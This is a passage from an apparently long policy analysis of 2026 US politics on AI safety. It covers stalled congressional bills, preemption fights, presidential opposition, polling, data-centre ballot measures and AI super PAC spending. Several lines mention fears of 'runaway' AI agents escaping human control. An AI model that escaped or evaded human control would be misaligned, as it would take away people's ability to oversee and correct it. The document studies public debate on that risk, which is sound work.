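The Senate negotiators had a different emphasis. Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Thune, the Republican majority leader, had begun their bill before the summer's alarm, building on an earlier one they got through committee in the previous Congress. The new bill's central idea was a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand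 proof that a developer was meeting it. But Cruz described the target as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the final text had followed his description, the law could have covered terrorists' use of AI but not the runaway AI that Congress had been warned about.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill comes closer to addressing the warning because it would require the Energy Department to assess the chance of loss of control. Hawley presented it as a modest step. He said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

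Sanders and Casar went furthest by proposing a pause in development, and they had only announced their bill when the other members began comparing proposals. A pause would respond most directly to Coxon's claim, but few other members supported one. Unlike the testing bills, it would also require rules on who decides when development can restart, and on what evidence.

### Why did none of them pass?

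Congress had little time to pass a law. When Coxon posted, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the election on 3 November. The Senate had about three weeks. Members would have had to introduce a bill, take it through committee, debate it and reconcile the two chambers' versions. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Senators can skip much of the procedure by unanimous consent, but then a single objection stops the bill, and at least one senator would probably have objected to a measure that the president had denounced.

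The calendar cannot fully explain why no law followed, because on 16 September the House found time to pass a measure telling state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. By then, House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the leadership had brought none of them to the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Four days would have been very little time for a complex safety law, but the Speaker decided how the House used them.

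House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the warnings were overstated. He said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and added that a moratorium would cause America to lose its lead over China. In the Senate, Thune supported a bill but doubted it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, pointed to the tight timetable and other priorities. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post, did not cover AI regulation in depth.

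#### The disagreement over state laws

Preemption, a federal rule's power to override state laws, divided people who otherwise wanted to regulate. Companies and many Republicans dislike having different rules in each state. But several states already had frontier-model laws, and safety advocates feared exchanging them for a weaker national standard.

Obernolte and Trahan had tried to accommodate both sides. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, their June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat also undercut the draft. The more limited July bill barred states from imposing new duties on developers in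 three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It left states free to protect children and to regulate how people use AI. But those three areas are the core of the state safety laws, and Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's, New York's and Illinois's.

The Senate talks had the same problem. Negotiators wanted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as AI-assisted nuclear or biological weapons. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, including whether they could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

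The talks stalled in under three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described Cantwell's public concerns. By 16 September, the window for acting before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

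#### Who should be in charge?

The main bills gave the job to three different departments. Trahan preferred Commerce because it would put the work "out in the open", rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus". Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, which runs the national laboratories, and Lieu and Moran gave the shutdown power to Homeland Security. Each department answers to its own committees in Congress, so the choice of department also decides which legislators will control the subject. Cantwell, despite her position, was not part of the core Senate negotiations.

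Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee to consolidate work on AI, and Lieu privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Some members objected that it would intrude on existing committees, but Solender found wide support for the idea. One senior Democrat liked it because the member's own staff would then not have to "waste" time learning about AI.

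#### The president's opposition

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

That last claim was partly true, as Anthropic had found in June. But those powers depend on what the president wants at the time, which is largely why members like Hawley wanted a statute. The posts were also somewhat at odds with his own June order on AI-enabled hacking. In September he dismissed the separate claim that AI might escape control and destroy humanity, and opposed legislation that would have addressed both that risk and hacking.

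On 29 September he brought technology executives to the White House for lunch and the signing of a 308-word voluntary safety pact, which he called "almost a constitution". Under the pact, leading laboratories are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, but as of 10 October the administration had not explained how. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the pact was "no substitute for hard law". The pact did give Republicans something to cite when voters asked what they had done, and it was signed the same day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled.

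Not every Republican followed him. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, disputed the word "hoax", though he too wanted regulation to start with standards proposed by the industry, which Congress might later write into law. Hawley and Cruz kept working on their bills. But they could expect little help from colleagues who would have to defy the president weeks before an election for a bill he might veto.

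#### Doubts about the messengers

Some members thought the warnings were too extreme to believe. "I think he's wrong," a senior Democrat on one House committee said anonymously of Coxon. The member added that people who made such "extreme predictions" usually damaged their own credibility, but conceded that Congress needed to understand AI better. The language that had made Coxon's post spread also made him less credible to lawmakers like this one. Their view may be more common than public statements suggest, since a politician gains nothing by openly telling frightened voters to calm down.

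Others suspected the companies' motives. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), a critique from the left, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money so fast that finances, more than safety, might explain their interest in a slowdown. It also argues that Congress could use existing laws. Trump voiced a similar suspicion from the right, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them.

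This is a fair reason to discount what chief executives say, particularly as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. It applies less to Coxon, who gave up his stake. It is also no reason to doubt the hacking incidents, which happened regardless of why people discussed them.

#### Which obstacles mattered most?

In Kingdon's terms, each chamber lacked something different. The House had a finished text in the FRONTIER Act, but its Speaker did not want to act. The Senate majority leader was writing a bill himself but had no agreed text when attention peaked. Trump's opposition made both problems worse. Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they hoped to control at least one chamber in January and then negotiate over state laws from a stronger position. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, was already calling AI a top priority for "the next Congress".

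Solender notes that major bipartisan laws now most often follow crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety acts passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The comparison is loose, since the semiconductor law was hardly a response to either event, and is useful mainly for showing how long such laws can take. Congress passed the three laws ten to nineteen months after the Capitol attack, so eight weeks without an AI law is little evidence of whether the alarm will eventually lead to one.

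### What can the next Congress change?

Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

Catastrophic risk will compete with other Democratic plans. Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, relays a Reuters report that the party was preparing bills on AI companies' liability for their products and on the effect of data centres on household energy prices. These bills would affect frontier developers, and liability might make them more careful, but neither kind would require testing models for dangerous capabilities. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations" that would also foster innovation. By 4 December, the party saw AI's rapid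 growth as a reason to act, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

A second House plan now competes with the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. Most of this resembles Obernolte and Trahan's bill. The main difference is that the SAFE AI Act would let states add stricter rules. Jacobs calls her plan "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to keep that freedom.

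Democrats will therefore have to agree among themselves on whether federal law should preempt state laws. A federal floor would satisfy safety advocates but would give companies and many Republicans less reason to support the bill, because state laws would still apply. The SAFE AI Act also remained an outline, and Beyer said its sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

Members have also been building institutions to keep their colleagues' attention on the subject. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes two of them:

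- Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, are starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus can organise briefings and gather support, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress set up in 1946. That committee could propose legislation to the House and Senate, so a true copy would reduce the rivalry between committees. The existing chairs would have to give up some of their power to create it.

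Control of Congress lets Democrats choose committee chairs, decide which bills reach the floor, and summon company executives and officials to explain the incidents. None of this needs Trump's approval, and hearings could keep attention on the issue even without a new incident. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith et al. (2026) expect that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

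Passing a statute is harder. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans there can block them. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which would take far more Republicans than the few who have sponsored safety bills. Democrats could attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto, but the bill's other supporters might refuse to risk their own priorities for those rules.

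Trump could also change his mind, as he had over the cybersecurity order. He would find it easier to accept a bill backed by Cruz and Thune than one from Sanders, especially if another serious incident made opposition politically damaging.

Even then, his administration would carry out the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary would appoint the official who writes the detailed rules and personally decide whether to suspend a dangerous model. Congress could complain if the secretary never used that power, but it could not order a suspension itself.

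## How much do voters care?

Members of Congress went home to campaign in the autumn of 2026 without passing an AI safety law, although polls showed that most Americans wanted stricter rules. Few members were obviously hurt politically by this. Most voters cared more about the cost of living, so politicians could disappoint them on AI without losing their votes.

### How many people want rules?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91 percent of the 1,202 adults interviewed thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI. The interviews took place on 24–27 September, about two weeks after Coxon's warning. "Guardrails" could mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban on new models, so it is easy to agree with.

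Quinnipiac also asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent were in favour. Given four options on the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

The table compares these answers with others from the same weeks. The University of Southern California (USC) figure comes from *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), and the Harris figure from MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The others come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, and from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which reports a survey by the Associated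 Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC).

| Poll | Sample | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Guardrails for AI are important | 91% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI | 86% |
| USC, October | 2,980 Americans | The government does too little to regulate AI | 76% |
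| Harris, published by 2 October | Voters | A bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% |
| Navigator, early October | Americans | There should be more regulation of AI | 66% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

Support was lower, but still about two-thirds, when people had to say they wanted more regulation than already exists. Only 12 percent of Navigator's respondents wanted less.

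None of these questions mentioned a cost to respondents themselves, such as higher prices. Competition with China, the Trump administration's main argument against regulation, mattered less to people than keeping AI under human control. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

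When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, 48 percent picked independent experts from outside government and industry, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent the AI companies. Speaker Johnson's view that the companies could police themselves was therefore unpopular, while the FRONTIER Act's use of outside auditors was close to what people said they wanted.

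### Where does AI rank?

AI looks much less important when people have to weigh it against other issues. The first two rows below come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The last comes from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff.

| Question | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is it among the most important issues in your vote? (AP-NORC, 1,119 adults, 8–12 October) | 35% | Economy, 85% |
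| Is it extremely important to your vote for Congress? (Gallup, registered voters, 1–19 October) | 30% (data-centre construction) | Iran, 47% |
| Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? (Navigator, early October) | 21% | Inflation and the cost of living, 61% |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (Punchbowl, congressional staff, April) | 6% | Inflation and the cost of living, 93% |

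AI polls best when respondents can name as many issues as they like. A vote for Congress is closer to naming a single issue, since one choice has to express a person's views on everything. In the AP Voter Poll on election day, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. The economy also ranked first in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) and Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

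These rankings are consistent with the 91 percent who want guardrails, because a person can want AI companies to pass safety tests and still vote on the price of groceries. Even voters who put AI first had no obvious party to vote for. In the September AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same month, reported a significant advantage for the Democrats, but among voters rather than all adults.

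AI became a higher priority for voters during 2026. The share of Navigator's respondents who put it among their top five issues rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. No other issue on Navigator's list grew as much in 2026, and by October AI was level with crime and taxes. Most of the increase came after August, which suggests that Coxon's warning and the news about runaway agents contributed. But candidates were also campaigning about data centres then, and Navigator's category was just "AI", so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from fear of catastrophe.

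Politicians act on what they think voters care about, and may be slow to notice when that changes. In April, only 6 percent of congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' top three issues, and that low expectation was probably about right. A member who still relied on it in September would have underestimated how much voters cared about AI, although the issue still ranked well behind health care.

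### What are people afraid of?

No single poll ranks all the main worries, so the order has to be pieced together. Navigator asked people to choose their top two from a list of broad concerns. Safety and security came first with 44 percent, followed by the economy and society with 35 percent each. That top category included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so people who chose it may have been worried about very different things.

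In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. A third is a large share for the second concern, which most people would have considered science fiction a few years earlier.

In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Campaigners can fairly cite this as a sign that the idea is no longer fringe. It is weaker evidence that people expect a catastrophe, because only 38 percent were very concerned, and people can be concerned about something they think is very unlikely.

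Parents' worries concern education and mental health. Kahn reports that polls have repeatedly found that majorities of Americans, including Republicans, fear AI's effects on schooling and children's mental health. Navigator's third group covered students who fail to develop needed skills, along with fake content and dependence on AI. Forty-six percent of mothers felt more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 percent of fathers.

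Fear for jobs is about as common as fear of losing control of AI, and it is growing. In the AP-NORC survey, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on his local motorway. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

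Employment figures give these workers some reason to worry, though economists disagree about the cause. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, mostly because of reduced hiring rather than layoffs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Canada's national statistics office, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and young people there also had a harder time getting jobs with little exposure to AI.

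Job fears may matter more politically than their share in polls suggests, because they connect AI to the issue voters already rank first. Navigator found that people uneasy about their finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, by 49 percent to 23 percent, while those who felt confident were more hopeful, by 44 percent to 29 percent. Candidates can therefore bring up AI while talking about the cost of living. But the resulting promises are likely to be about wages, retraining or layoffs, which have little to do with the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

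### The revolt against data centres

Voters have acted on their views about AI most clearly over data centres. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre near them, 48 percent strongly. In September Quinnipiac found 72 percent opposed to one in their community and 21 percent in favour. People worried about demand for electricity and water, noise from cooling systems and generators, and land use. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said public acceptance of AI is tested when it comes to a physical location.

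On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures that affected data centres. They chose the more restrictive side in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The apparent exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, and its local governments had already passed 125 moratoriums on data centres before the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Granville, Piqua and several other communities then banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power. Costello and Nissley (2026), in *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, describe the result as overwhelming. In Wisconsin, voters in one community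 gave themselves a veto over any development costing more than $450 million. Some measures elsewhere, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

Such measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organised, so 40 victories out of 41 overstate national opposition. But the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls found that about 70 percent of people across the country were opposed, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary statewide ban on new construction.

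Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won his Senate race in Ohio after making data centres a central part of his campaign and calling his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races, even though groups that favour faster AI development spent heavily. How much it helped is uncertain. Trump's approval rating was between 32 and 36 percent in the autumn, and the opposition party usually gains seats in midterm elections, so Brown might have won without focusing on data centres.

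### Does this anger help rules on catastrophic risk?

Anger about data centres could help AI governance by making politicians more willing to confront AI companies. A resident who opposes a data centre and a researcher who fears losing control of AI both want companies to move more slowly, so they may support the same candidates. Democrats who won votes by attacking data centres also have a reason to keep AI on the agenda. When Congress won't act, opponents can turn to local governments, a new "venue" in Baumgartner and Jones's sense. If enough local governments refused data centres, developers might struggle to find the computing power to train larger models.

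But responding to the same anger could use up the time and political will available for AI. The solutions to residents' complaints do nothing about dangerous models. A company can build in another county, install quieter cooling or pay for its own power plant, and then train the same system. Legislators can vote for cheaper electricity and tell constituents that they have stood up to the AI industry. Environmental concern has a similar limitation. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, found that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. A data centre that did no environmental harm would address that concern, but it could still run a model capable of helping hackers.

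Congress's record so far fits the second argument better, since the House passed its data-centre electricity measure in September but has passed no safety bill. However, that measure was much simpler and less contested, so its passage does not show that safety rules would have passed without it. Legislators could connect the two issues by letting companies build large data centres only if they submit their models for testing. The November measures Trapnell describes include no such condition, and a town council has no staff who could judge the tests.

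### Are the parties dividing?

Majorities in both parties want more regulation, but Democrats want it more.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| The government does too little to regulate AI (USC) | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Labow reports that similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more on the environment and on competition with other countries. Republicans also supported fairly strong measures. In a poll of Republican voters cited by Kahn, 79 percent favoured government tests before a model's release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The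 poll was released by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules. Mentioning a threat to national security probably raised support for blocking models, but a result that high is hard to explain by wording alone.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The three polls in the table asked different questions, so they do not form a trend. Democrats accounted for much of the past year's rise in environmental concern, which points to a widening gap on that subject. Republicans have so far not followed Trump on regulation. In October, weeks after his "hoax" posts, most of them still told Navigator and USC that they wanted more regulation. 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI, but his overall approval was 36 percent in another AP-NORC survey, so the low rating may mostly reflect people's general opinion of him.

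Research on other issues suggests that this agreement could disappear quickly. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave Americans stronger and weaker arguments about oil drilling and immigration, and told them where the parties stood. People who read that the parties were not far apart tended to side with the stronger argument, while those who read that the parties were deeply divided followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in their opinions. If AI safety became a party issue, new evidence of danger might therefore change fewer minds.

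*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) links Republicans' growing scepticism about climate change to the prominence of Democratic politicians in news coverage of it. Voters may react against the other party as well as follow their own. Democrats who campaign on AI could therefore win attention for the issue while making it harder for Republican colleagues to join them.

AI has not reached that point, partly because Trump, Cruz and Hawley disagree about it in public. Their voters and donors are divided too. Kahn writes that many religious conservatives regard AI as a kind of false god, while some of Trump's richest supporters build it. As long as the party remains divided, Republicans in Congress can back safety rules without seeming to change sides.

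## What can industry money and lobbying achieve?

Most Americans want stricter AI rules, but few choose candidates based on the issue. That gives an opening to people who care strongly about AI policy and can pay for advertising. In the 2026 elections, super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Their preferred candidates won the easy races and lost most of the close ones. Companies have had clearer success in changing the text of proposed rules.

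### The two networks

Technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network, in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The network supports light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws. It copied the structure of Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, and has one committee for Democrats (Think Big) and one for Republicans (American Mission).

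Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run its party committees. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit parent, Public First Action, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped policy (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the money from being spent on elections. But a gift like this can free other donations for campaigning, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network another $1 million.

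The two rival sides share some aims. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some guardrails and protections for children online. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural once Congress had a "comprehensive federal approach". The two sides mainly disagree about how strong a federal law must be before it replaces state laws, a question that also divided the Senate negotiators in September.

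Outsiders cannot check how much either network says it raised, because each includes a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). By July, its three super PACs had reported $75.8 million, according to a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, but its three super PACs had reported $9.2 million.

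Spending is better documented, because super PACs must report it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker that sorts the committees by their aims. By 6 November, committees favouring faster development had spent $27.9 million, and those favouring safety rules or opposing the industry more broadly had spent $44.4 million. The combined total is lower than White's, probably because the two trackers include different committees. In both trackers, more of the money helped Democrats or supporters of regulation than one might expect from an industry that many people accuse of spending to avoid regulation.

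### The fight over Alex Bores

Both networks spent far more on the House primary in Manhattan's 12th District than on any other race. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to defeat him as a warning to other legislators, and it spent just over $8 million trying.

Supporters of regulation spent more than twice as much to help Bores. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts their total at more than $18 million, including about $12 million from Public First, while Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Three-quarters of the donations to Bores's own campaign came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy advocates of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

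Bores narrowly lost the primary on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also wanted to halt data centre construction. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that on election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had beaten the candidate it attacked, but the winner supported much the same policies. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue the network should have backed Bores.

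Neither side can show that its money changed the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports regulation, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash against them brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's explanation leaves out the $18 million in advertising that favoured Bores, which may have helped him as much as the backlash did. Lasher was also the favourite, and had help from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

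The race had a clearer effect on Leading the Future. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Carson called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a strategic victory, because it showed that donors who favour regulation could outspend the industry's committees. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, dismissed this as spin.

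### Why a win rate misleads

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to CNBC. Every candidate Public First Action supported had won except Bores. Most of the candidates would have won anyway, so these records overstate the groups' influence.

White's election guide covers AI and cryptocurrency committees together and sorts their contests by how close they were expected to be, based on forecasts or polls. Safe bets made up 61 percent of the committees' contests but received 18 percent of their money, while competitive contests made up 26 percent and received 72 percent. Giving a small sum to a candidate who is sure to win may earn some gratitude, and it improves the committee's record of backing winners.

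Fairshake, the clearest example, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The table counts only AI money, because cryptocurrency committees spent more than twice as much and their largest defeat, in Ohio's Senate race, would dominate any combined figure. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes the 12 competitive races that had been decided by the morning after the election. In three of them, the only money listed came from cryptocurrency groups, so the table covers the other nine. It includes money that committees spent in the same candidates' primaries.

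| Race | AI money | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million | Elect Darline Graham (R) | Failed |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | Elect Mike Rogers (R) | Failed |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Re-elect Susan Collins (R) | Failed |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Elect Ashley Hinson (R) | Failed |
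| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | Re-elect Roger Marshall (R) | Failed |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 | Elect Laurie Buckhout (R) | Failed |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Defeat Buckhout | Succeeded |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 | Elect Rhett Marques (R) | Failed |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000; You Can Push Back, $977,000 | Replace Gabe Evans (R) with Manny Rutinel (D) | Succeeded |
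| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 | Re-elect Pete Ricketts (R) | Succeeded |

By this count, roughly three quarters of the AI money went to the losing side (about $7.6 million, against $2.5 million to the winning side). Leading the Future and the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that Gage describes as its ally, lost all six of their races. Groups that want stronger rules won three of their four. Stan's figure for South Carolina is $4.8 million, which would make the overall record slightly worse. Another four competitive races were still undecided, including Montana's 1st District, where American Mission had spent about $590,000.

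These races account for only about an eighth of all the AI money, so they are a narrow test. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, by Sledge's count, and a few hundred thousand dollars has the best chance of mattering there. In a district that reliably elects one party, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober before a Republican primary in Texas, and he won the nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. So the voters who chose him were not endorsing light regulation, though he may still remember who paid for the advertisement.

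### What the election results cannot show

Candidates' party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. The two sides supported eight Republicans between them, and seven lost. Both attempts to defeat a Republican succeeded. Democrats won both chambers that night, so Leading the Future might have lost its six races whatever voters thought of AI. The Republican whom Public First supported also lost.

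AI may have contributed to the swing itself. In South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But respondents could give many other issues the same rating, and other polls put the economy well ahead. Gage also reports that two groups critical of the industry tried to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost. As with any win rate, some of those candidates might have lost anyway.

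The threat of spending may also influence politicians before anyone votes. A modest donation ordinarily serves mainly to get a lobbyist's call answered first, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs are closing in on the almonds*. Fairshake showed in 2024 that a network could instead threaten to fund a politician's opponent. It spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, claimed credit when he lost, and then saw Congress pass a major law that the cryptocurrency industry wanted. If a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of similar treatment, election results will not show that influence.

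Evidence from 2026 suggests that this fear has faded, at least for now. Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million in cryptocurrency money spent to stop him. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state senate seat. Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the Bores race, but that politicians did not particularly fear it afterward. Calvin has a reason to want other politicians to believe this, but Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and donors who could easily give more.

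### Lobbying between elections

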